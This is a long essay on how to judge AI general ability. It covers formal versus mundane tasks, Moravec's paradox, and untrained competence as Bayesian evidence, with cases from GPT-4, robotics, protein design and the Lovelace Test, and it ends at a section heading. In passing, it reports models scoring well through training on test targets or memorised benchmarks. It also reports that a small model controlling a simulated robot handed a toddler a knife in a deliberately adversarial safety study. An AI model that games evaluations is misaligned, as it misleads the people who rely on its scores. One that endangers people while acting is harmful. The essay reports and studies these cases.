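# Should AI be judged by what surprises us? Unexpected competence, formal tasks and the measurement of general ability

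## The question, and the terms it needs

Anyone who builds, buys, regulates or criticises an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a way to judge its ability. The usual method is to give it a set of tasks and count how many it gets right. People disagree about which tasks deserve the most weight, and this matters more now that systems succeed at work very few humans can do.

Suppose one company trains a system on mathematics, and the system correctly proves a theorem that specialists have failed to prove. A second company trains a system to continue passages of text. Some months after release, a user discovers that it can suggest what is wrong with an old tractor from a written description of the engine noise, a use nobody at the company had considered. The disagreement is about which success is better evidence of general ability. One argument favours the proof because it was hard and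 anyone with the right training can check it. The other favours the tractor diagnosis: the company did nothing to bring that skill about, so it presumably grew out of something broader.

Here, a success is better evidence of general ability the more likely a generally able system is to achieve it, compared with a narrow system built for that one purpose. A superb proof from a machine that can only prove theorems is valuable, but it isn't a sign of breadth. The difficulty of the theorem and the surprise of onlookers may be useful clues, but neither is enough to show that a system has general ability.

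As of December 2026, AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and software has checked several of the year's proofs line by line. But their mathematical ability has had odd gaps. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen contrasts AI solutions to research-level problems with an AI system's answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

### General ability, and tests of it

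General ability is the capacity to succeed across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. *Designing Agents*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a range from a machine that paints one particular part to an agent that can survive in arbitrary environments and accept new tasks while it runs. The painting machine would need to be redesigned or reprogrammed to paint a different part, and even more so to do an unrelated task such as washing a dog. Insects can adapt to complex, changing surroundings but cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. The textbook suggests that humans may be the only full example of the flexible agent, and even they need time to adjust to a new environment.

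People disagree about how much each kind of task should count. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats intelligence as a bundle of features that vary separately, including learning, planning, knowledge, abstraction and efficiency under limited resources. Nguyen uses this view to explain why informed people judge similar systems so differently. One group that tested GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, thought it could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has rated current systems below a house cat because they plan and reason poorly. Another critic looked at efficiency and saw only enormous models trained heavily on test targets. These people are mostly weighing different features when they judge intelligence, so any single figure for general ability depends on how someone chose to weight those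 features.

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, which may differ from how it performs on one occasion. A system that can add may still get a sum wrong because the question is oddly worded, or it may guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question that it cannot solve. Researchers usually estimate capabilities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

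A benchmark also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how this can fail. Researchers had given their language benchmarks names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and "Reading Comprehension Dataset". When the best systems passed the human scores, which typically came from crowdsourced workers, newspapers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities in their titles. Many also allowed shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, if the correct option in a reading test is the longest one more often than chance would predict, a system can score well by learning to favor longer options.

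Language models have improved a great deal since 2021, but we still can't assume that a model has an ability because it scores well on a benchmark named after that ability. Mitchell recalls a remedy from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained about programmers who named the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anybody that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. The remedy also works for benchmarks, where we can replace the title with G0034 and ask what a high score would lead a sceptical reader to believe.

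A record of correct proofs has excellent construct validity as a measure of theorem proving, but its validity as a measure of general ability is disputed.

### Formal tasks and the other kinds

A formal task is a task with explicit rules and a checkable answer, such as a proof, a calculation or a board game. The term comes from Elaine Rich's widely used AI textbook of the 1980s, which divided the field's problems into mundane, formal and expert tasks. Teachers kept this scheme for decades, and the slides for the University of Washington's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2009) still use it. The slides list vision, speech, understanding and translating language, reasoning, and controlling a robot as mundane tasks. The formal tasks are games such as chess and Othello, along with logic, geometry, calculus and proofs about computer programs. The expert tasks include engineering design,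 medical diagnosis and stock market prediction.

The statement of a formal task contains everything needed to decide whether an attempt succeeded, as two of the course's examples show. A chess program receives a starting position, the rules, and the criteria for winning. A theorem prover receives the facts that every human is an animal and that every animal eats and drinks, and must prove that every human eats.

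Another example from the same slides is the instruction to pick up a big red block. Whether a block counts as big depends on the other blocks, and perhaps on what the speaker wants it for. People follow such instructions easily but could not write down how they do it. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) makes the general point that people carry out many tasks tacitly, without being able to state the rules they follow. Expert tasks fall somewhere in between. Medicine has many written rules, but it may take months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or two good doctors may never agree on it.

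The division applies to tasks, not to whole subjects. The same mathematician may decide whether a proof is valid, which is a formal task, and whether the theorem was worth proving, which is not.

Rich's labels also reflect how hard tasks are for people, who learn mundane tasks in childhood, formal tasks through schooling, and expert tasks through years of schooling. Machines could do some formal tasks before they could do many mundane ones, so the labels don't give a ranking for machines in which success at formal tasks implies success at mundane ones.

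### Moravec's paradox

In the early decades of AI, many researchers used a task's difficulty for humans as their measure of intelligence. Schank and Riesbeck recall that chess and theorem proving attracted the most interest largely because they were especially hard, and so doing them seemed to show intelligence. Researchers made good progress on both. Machines that could see, walk or hold an ordinary conversation turned out to be far harder to build.

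In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This remark was generalised as Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

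Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had a billion years to refine perception and movement, which now work so well that we do not notice them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and people find it hard because they are still bad at it. If that is right, a person's sense of difficulty is mainly information about people. Mitchell applies the point to researchers at Google DeepMind, who called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains" after their program AlphaGo had triumphed at it. "Challenging for whom?" Mitchell asks. The psychologist Gary Marcus had offered charades as a counterexample, a party game that children enjoy and that was far beyond any AI system when Mitchell was writing.

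In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would sample all tasks, rate how difficult each is for people and for machines, and measure the correlation. Researchers instead draw their examples from the tasks that interest them. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, also get little attention, because work on them makes no progress. Excluding these two groups leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces a negative correlation.

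To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people and 100 are hard only for machines. Four in five of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, so human difficulty is a good guide across the whole set, but it is wrong for all 200 tasks that are hard for only one of the two.

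Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Even if reasoning is recent, it builds on much older machinery, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without that machinery. The reasoning programs Moravec admired in the 1970s solved problems like stacking blocks but failed outside such closed settings.

This criticism weakens the paradox as a law for predicting which abilities machines will gain next, but it does less to restore "hard for us" as a measure of machines. The tasks people pick to show off or embarrass an AI system come disproportionately from the interesting corners, where human difficulty misleads most. Experts' rules of thumb also conflict. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent figure in machine learning, suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. That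 is nearly the opposite of Moravec's rule, and good examples support each. Anyone who argues from the difficulty of a theorem to the ability of the machine that proved it therefore needs a further reason to think the theorem was hard for machines of that type.

### Two meanings of "unexpected"

The tractor case appeals to a different intuition, that unexpected success deserves extra credit. But the word "unexpected" conflates two properties. Unexpected competence here means success that a stated group of people did not foresee, so it depends on who the observers are. Untrained competence is success at something the developers did not target in training, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

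Computer vision is an example of a competence that was trained for but not foreseen. Researchers had worked for decades on programs to recognise objects in pictures, and people used to cite vision as a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox. Performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013 because of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which had become practical on graphics processors. Narayanan notes in the essay for AI as Normal Technology that most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Developers trained these networks directly to recognise objects, but people who had considered vision hard for machines did not expect the improvement.

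The reverse case is less famous. In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from the web, and found that it could also translate a little between French and English, badly. A year later the company trained a much larger model, GPT-3, on the same kind of objective. Its researchers expected skills of this sort to improve with size, tested for them, and found that translation had improved a good deal. The training never set translation as a goal, and the people running it had predicted the gain. (The training text did contain some French. "Untrained" means that the training did not aim at the task, and a model may still have met examples of it.)

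The two properties are easy to confuse because outsiders can seldom inspect a system's training, so they use their own surprise as a stand-in. But the argument for the tractor depends on the company not having trained for tractors, whether or not anyone was surprised.

### Four positions and what divides them

One camp holds that competence a system wasn't trained for is the best evidence of general ability, because narrow training cannot explain it. A second prefers formal tasks such as proofs, where success is a matter of fact rather than the judge's impression. A third wants to define general ability in theory first, then build tests to fit. A fourth would judge AI systems by how well they do the work people pay for. Narayanan comes close to this last view in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, warning that evaluating a model does not show whether products are useful.

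These camps disagree on four questions, one of which is whose expectations count. A developer, a panel of specialists and the general public will find different results unexpected, and all of them may think less of a feat once a machine has done it.

They also disagree about whether success on formal tasks carries over to work without clear rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that every advance, however small, lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell repeats a comparison from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The criticism applies to theorem proving, but it applies equally to the tractor example, which also shows only one skill, however surprising.

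Another question is what makes a machine's mathematical result impressive, if its difficulty for people is a doubtful guide. Possible criteria include length, novelty and usefulness to mathematicians, and a result may meet one without meeting the others.

The remaining question is how to tell a real unexpected ability from an illusion. In the tractor case, if the training text included a repair forum where one person described the same noise and another named the worn part, the system may have done little more than retrieve an answer. If it can also diagnose engines that no forum discussed, the user has stronger evidence of a real ability.

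## The case for judging AI by abilities nobody trained it for

A company that trains a system to pass a test has shown, when the system passes, that its training works. People who prefer untrained competence accept this, but point out that a system that can do nothing else could have got the same result, or nearly. Practice on a million integrals will produce a machine that does integrals, whether it has learned something broad or just a large stock of tricks for integrals. Success at something the training did not target is harder to explain as a stock of narrow tricks.

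Employers reason the same way about job candidates. They learn little from an exam mark if the candidate rehearsed the same questions, and they may learn more from an unfamiliar problem in the interview.

As with the tractor, nobody has to be surprised for the argument to work. (Whether a machine can surprise us is an older question, on which Alan Turing disagreed with Ada Lovelace.)

### The argument in numbers

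A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the hypotheses are that a system has general ability and that it is narrow. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.20 that it is general. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

Take first a test for which the developers trained heavily. A general system passes it with probability 0.95 and a narrow one with probability 0.80, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of general ability:

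(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 0.23

On a task it wasn't trained for, a general system might succeed with probability 0.40, and a narrow one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so success raises the probability that the system is general from 0.20 to 0.08/0.096, or about 0.83.

| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | General ability, starting from 0.20 |
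|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the trained test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fails the trained test | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Succeeds at the untrained task | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Fails the untrained task | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Failing the untrained task is only moderate evidence against a system's generality, because even a general system fails it more often than not. Failing the trained test is much stronger evidence. So trained tests are still useful for ruling systems out, even if passing one is only weak evidence of generality.

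This result depends on the assumption that the system was not trained on the task. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it was, and that the pass rates would then return to 0.95 for a general system and 0.80 for a narrow one. A narrow system's overall chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.098, nearly five times what it was. A success now raises the probability of general ability to only 0.54. If the chance of hidden coverage is one in four, that probability is 0.38. It is hard to find out what a system's training covered, and doubts of this size are common.

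The calculation also assumes that somebody picked the task in advance. Suppose users try fifty unrelated things and we hear only that something worked. If the attempts are independent, a narrow system with a 0.02 chance at each has a 0.64 chance of at least one success. A general system will almost certainly have one too, so the news raises the probability that the system is general from 0.20 to just 0.28. The tractor story is a bit like this, since nobody counted the users whose odd requests failed.

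### How training for one thing can produce another

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Stefano Nolfi, 2023) gives a fairly detailed account of how language models acquire abilities that nobody trained into them. Predicting the next word accurately requires a good grasp of the preceding text, and that grasp requires other skills, so the model acquires those skills indirectly.

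If an open chest in a story contains only an old key, and "you" pick up the key, the next sentence may have you unlock a door, but it can't have you take an apple from the chest. The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so. A model that keeps track of the chest's contents will predict the continuation better than one that doesn't. Similarly, a model that distinguishes what happened in a story from what a character knows about it will better predict what the character says.

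Nolfi finds the same pattern in evolution and robotics. Evolution favoured efficient replication, and wings and legs arose as side effects. Groups of robots selected for their skill at foraging also developed a way of signalling to each other. But a skill is less likely to appear when its link to what is rewarded is more indirect, so Nolfi gives three reasons why so many indirectly rewarded skills appeared in language models. First, prediction error is very informative, because almost any gain in knowledge reduces it. Second, text is easier to predict than a robot's physical surroundings, where small differences grow over time. Third, a huge amount of text is available. Nolfi adds that skills acquired at the same time tend to work together, which is why we can get at a model's factual knowledge by asking in plain language.

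There is some direct evidence that models build such internal machinery. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes an experiment by Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues, who trained a small language model on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second, tiny network that could recover the board position from the first one's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one of the pieces, the model changed its moves to fit the new position. This is better evidence than good play alone, because it bears on how the model chooses its moves.

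Nolfi's account supports the argument for untrained competence, but it also makes the meaning of "untrained" less clear. If predicting stories rewards a model for keeping track of characters' beliefs, then the training encouraged that skill, even though nobody listed it as a goal. Skills can therefore be more or less untrained. Keeping track of beliefs is closer to the training than steering a robot is, so success at the robot task should count for more.

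Nolfi also doubts that these abilities are as unpredictable as people say. Human minds shaped human language, so the abilities useful for understanding it are probably ones that humans have. On this view, a model trained on human text should not develop abilities unknown to humans, although it may have a combination of skills that no single person has. Nolfi contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies new to human players. The contrast has weakened since 2023, because developers have added a great deal of trial-and-error training to language models. Even if Nolfi is right, the likelihood ratio depends on how often a narrow system would have a skill, not on whether humans have it.

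### What sorting programs do without being told

An experiment with much simpler systems helps test that last point. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied programs that put a list of numbers in order, looking for behaviour that nobody had coded. Levin, the senior author, is a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build a body. The team liked sorting programs because they are only a few lines long and have no room for a hidden mechanism.

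Normally one central program compares and moves the numbers. The team instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of a simple rule. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if the neighbour is larger. They also "froze" some cells, which then did not move when the rule required it. The lists still sorted themselves, and fewer numbers ended up out of order than in conventional programs with the same kind of damage.

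The team also found that the lists sometimes became less ordered before their order increased further, as when a walker steps back from a fence to go around it. They called this "delayed gratification" and scored it by how far the later gain exceeded the earlier loss. The code has no step for noticing that a move has failed, yet bubble sort's average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. Insertion sort, another standard method, showed a smaller rise, and selection sort showed no clear trend.

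"Delayed gratification" is the kind of name that Drew McDermott would have replaced with a neutral label such as G0034, to avoid implying an ability the program may not have. The delayed gratification score was already 0.24 without obstacles, so a good part of the effect isn't a response to them.

The other, stranger finding came from mixing cells that followed different rules in the same list. The cells could not detect which rule a neighbour followed. At the start, about half of them sat next to one of their own type, as expected by chance. In the mixture of bubble and selection cells, this share peaked at 0.72 partway through the sort, then fell back to half as the numbers reached their final order. In a control experiment where both groups ran the same rule, the peak was 0.65. The other two pairings peaked at 0.65 and 0.69, against 0.61 and 0.57 for their controls. So the cells did cluster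 by type, though the controls account for much of the 0.72 peak.

Zhang and colleagues accept that mundane differences in efficiency can explain the clustering. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as the other two methods, so its cells may reach their part of the list early and sit together until the slower ones arrive. When the team allowed repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive to the end, clusters survived in the two mixtures that included selection sort but not in the mixture of two equally slow methods.

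Their wider lesson seems right: people who wrote every line of a program may still have to run experiments to find out everything it will do. But these lists can only sort, which makes them about as narrow as a system can be, and they still produced behaviour that nobody coded. If any uncoded behaviour counted as untrained competence, the probability of seeing it in a narrow system would be far above 0.02, and the likelihood ratio would fall sharply. Clustering by type wasn't a task at all, so it doesn't count as the success at a demanding task that the argument requires.

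### The improvised tests of GPT-4

In 2023 a Microsoft Research group led by Sébastien Bubeck, which had early access to GPT-4, put the argument into practice in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The researchers largely set standard benchmarks aside because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text and had to assume that it included the public benchmarks or something close to them. They were also looking for breadth, which a fixed list of questions covers poorly. So they made up their own tasks, in a style they compared to psychology.

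In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language of drawing commands for scientific documents. GPT-4 had learned from text and had no obvious reason to be good at this, but it produced a crude, recognisable unicorn. The researchers then deleted the commands for the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. A model that had merely memorised a drawing would be less likely to repair an altered one. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top.

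Because of results like these, the researchers called GPT-4 an early form of general intelligence, but they also reported clear failures. The model got short sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong when it answered straight away, and it did poorly on tasks that required planning.

Bubeck's explanation of the successes is close to Nolfi's. He suggested to Scientific American that a model has to find more general rules as its data becomes more varied, until the only principle behind all the data is that intelligent beings wrote it. This is a conjecture, and the unicorn drawing doesn't test it.

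The method has weaknesses, some of which the group acknowledged. The same people invented the tasks, chose which to publish and judged the answers, so readers can't tell how many attempts each success took. An improvised task also stops being new once it is published, and drawing a unicorn in TikZ became as public as any benchmark question.

Scientific American reports that the philosopher Raphaël Millière ran a similar trial with a better control in March 2023. He gave a GPT model a short program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number, and the model worked out the right result without running the program on a computer. When he asked for the number without the program, the model got it wrong, so it had apparently not just recalled the answer the first time. Other researchers confirmed the ability and found that it failed on longer calculations.

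### Robots

By late 2026 the examples were more demanding. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, promoting its skill at operating computers and showing 3D models it had made. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that within about a week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good. Other people got Astra to slice cucumbers and solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation, and it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics.

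In 2023 Google researchers got a language model to control a robot's gripper by training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. By contrast, Astra, which OpenAI sold as a general model, specified gripper positions directly. It was too slow for most real jobs, pausing for seconds before each movement. But Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it had "kind of shocked people" in the field.

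Demonstrations that spread online are a selected sample, and the fifty-attempts calculation applies to them. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a more systematic test. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

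GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, succeeded in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor delivered. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

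The models had some relevant training, since they controlled the robot through coding tools and their developers train them heavily to write code. They also had practice episodes, so the task is partly a test of quick learning. OpenAI employs roboticists, and outsiders don't know whether Astra's training included robot data. Still, playing a tune with a robot's fingers is very different from ordinary programming, and I expect few systems built only to write code would adapt to it after five tries.

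The failures fit an older pattern, since machines have always found mundane tasks like loading laundry hard. A general system can fail many untrained tasks, so the failures don't refute general ability, but they do limit how much we should infer from the successes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in Anthropic's Claude models. The models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

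### Proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported success in designing small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein, a common first step towards a drug. This field usually relies on specialised biology models. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs for five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound to the right one. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 hits for one target and only one for another.

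The specialised design model RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 notes in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In a second experiment, the OpenAI models wrote new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions still bound.

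A general model that does half as well as a purpose-built one, at a job nobody prepared it for, would still be impressive evidence of breadth. But the assumption that nobody prepared it is doubtful. To investigate this, Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the order of the amino acids shuffled. A model that has learned from large collections of sequences should do much better on the real proteins.

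Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. Tu concluded that Anthropic had trained its latest models on protein sequences at scale, which would mean their skill with proteins came from that training. The GPT models, including GPT-6.2, showed almost no difference between the two. OpenAI's result may therefore be closer to untrained competence, although GPT-6.2 could have learned a lot from papers about proteins and code for designing them.

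Other researchers suspect that AI models rely heavily on memory in the related task of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Ouyang takes that view in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, and Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that AI agents' predictions became much less accurate without access to databases. OpenAI cautioned that memorisation may have affected some of its computer benchmarks, according to oaoage. A new protein that binds in the laboratory is harder to attribute to memory, though it may resemble a known one.

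### Hassabis's test of invention

Researchers can keep an answer out of the training data by using only data from before anyone knew it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He has also asked whether a system could invent a game as good as Go, whereas AlphaGo only played Go well.

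A pass would be very strong evidence of general ability, provided the training data contained no later text, such as a modern preface to an old book. A failure would be very weak evidence against it, since almost no human physicist could have done what Einstein did, and people don't lack general ability because of that. Suppose a general system would pass with probability 0.01 and a narrow one with probability 0.0001. A failure would then lower our probability that the system is general from 0.20 to about 0.198. There is also far less text from before 1911 than modern developers use, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from.

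Tu used the same idea on a much smaller scale. With Leo Tianlai Chen, Tu collected 56 proteins that had no close earlier relatives and first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. The latest Claude models could still predict them. They can't have memorized those particular proteins, but this doesn't affect Tu's conclusion about training on protein sequences, because a question can be new to a model that was trained in the skill it tests.

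### Toddlers, cats and mathematicians

Some sceptics about general AI would be more moved by a system that behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat than by one that behaved like a mathematician. They are unimpressed by high scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that research mathematicians wrote and that can in some cases take experts weeks. They point out that language models scored above 100 on IQ tests for years while being unable to do most of what people with such scores can do. Playing chess at grandmaster level may require creativity from a person but not from a computer. And if these systems happen to be well suited to mathematics, their success at it might transform that field and nothing else.

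People who take FrontierMath more seriously reply that the comparison with IQ tests is poor. IQ tests predict other abilities in humans, but nobody designed their questions to resemble the work itself. Mathematicians wrote the hardest FrontierMath problems to be like their own research. If success on something so similar doesn't change your mind, it is hard to see what could count as advance evidence of an ability. This reply is about mathematical research, so its defenders can accept that a system might do important mathematics and still be an unreliable personal assistant.

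The reply has held up well on that narrower question, because AI systems have since settled famous open problems. It does not refute the sceptics' preference for toddlers. A toddler spends all day handling small situations that nobody planned and makes up its own goals, and it is hard to imagine a narrow system doing the same. An AI would have to show that whole range of behaviour in unfamiliar places, though, because a few charming moments would be weak evidence. A language model can write convincingly in the voice of a curious toddler because it has learned from a lot of text about toddlers. A company could also train a robot to chase string, and its cat-like play would then be another trained skill, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

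## Attempts to define surprise, and where each one fails

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of computers in general, the programmer deserves the credit for anything clever a computer does, and our surprise is not evidence about the machine. Several people have since tried to define the kind of surprise that would count as evidence against her claim, and each definition fails for a different reason.

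### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) thought Lovelace was right about the machines she knew, or at least that she had no evidence they could originate anything, but it doesn't follow that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If one of those machines can originate things, then in a sense the Engine could have too.

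Turing then looked for a version of the objection that he could test. Some people say that a machine never does anything really new, but he asked who could be sure that their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught. He preferred the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered it from experience. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget the assumption, and then get a result he hadn't expected.

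Taken alone, this mostly shows that Turing calculated carelessly. His more important argument was that people think machines can't surprise us because they assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this fallacy. Chess is a counterexample. A child can learn the rules in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win from any given position, but no player knows the answer just from knowing the rules. Similarly, a programmer who knows a machine's rules can still learn something new when the machine works out their consequences.

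This answers Lovelace if she meant that programmers always know what their programs will do. It does much less to show that surprise is a sign of ability. Turing once set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He was making a different point, that we can fail to find the laws behind a system's behaviour even when it has them. But the example also shows that outsiders can find a program's replies unpredictable without having any reason to think it can do anything else.

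Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, calls Turing's reply "a bit quick" because it relies on an ambiguity in the word "surprise". In the everyday sense, a surprise is anything we failed to anticipate, which happens constantly because people predict so badly. In a stronger sense, a surprise makes us reconsider our understanding of the world or of our place in it. Turing's voltages surprised him only in the everyday sense. Delacroix thinks computers could also surprise us in the stronger sense, as a work of art can.

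Turing expected his critics to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. That seems right, but it means that surprise always depends partly on who is surprised, which the later definitions try to control for.

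### The Lovelace Test

Turing is better known for proposing that a machine should try to pass for a human in a written conversation. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues thought this encouraged programmers to trick the judges. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a replacement that turns on what the programmer can explain. An artificial agent passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

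1. The agent produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
2. The output is not a fluke of the hardware. It results from processes that the agent can repeat.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

The second condition excludes accidents. In a passage reproduced in tra38's blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), the three researchers imagine a factory robot that mistakenly fixes a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers see the result as the start of a wonderful new kind of car. The robot deserves no credit for inventing it, because it only malfunctioned. This also answers Turing, whose surprises came from his own carelessness. The blogger asks who originated the new car if the designers, the programmers and the robot did not, a question the passage leaves open.

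A software bug can recur, so the third condition has to exclude bugs. In Bringsjord's *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, the designer knows the agent's architecture, may freeze the agent and inspect its parts, and can take months or even a year or two to explain the output. Bringsjord also tightens the condition there, so that it is met only if the designer cannot explain the output by appeal to the agent's architecture, store of knowledge and core functions.

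Two examples show how strict Bringsjord meant the test to be. OTTER, a program that searches for proofs, would fail even if it settled a question that had defeated mathematicians for decades and newspapers called it brilliant. Its designer could still say what premises it started from, how it searched and which rules of inference it applied, which Bringsjord considers a perfect explanation. BRUTUS, a story-writing program he built with Ferrucci, also fails. It can write that a character's eyes were "like big bleeding suns", but only because Ferrucci had put "bleeding" on a list of bizarre modifiers and written a template for such comparisons.

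*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the standard objection to Bringsjord's test, which is that no machine could ever pass it. The objection is that anyone with the resources to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. This applies to learning systems too, because the designer could work out what data would have led to the output. Bringsjord would probably agree, since one of his own premises is that intelligent agents, in the textbook sense, fail his test.

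The objection looks weaker now that developers build systems they don't fully understand. Developers can describe a language model's architecture, its training and the arithmetic that selects each word, but they can seldom explain why it wrote one proof rather than another. Whether the model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If a general description of how it works is enough, every program fails, including any that deserves to pass.

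If the designer's explanation has to account for the particular output in detail, even very limited machines pass the test. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes an engineer who uses simulated evolution to develop a robot that clears litter from office floors. The robot picks up 72% of the litter, but the engineer can only make educated guesses about how its sensors and motors achieve this. On this strict reading, the robot meets all three conditions, although it can only pick up litter.

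A model that passed the test would also stop passing, with its abilities unchanged, if researchers learned to trace its outputs back to their causes. The test therefore measures how well the designers understand the model, which is useful to know for other reasons but is a poor guide to what the model can do.

### Riedl's revision

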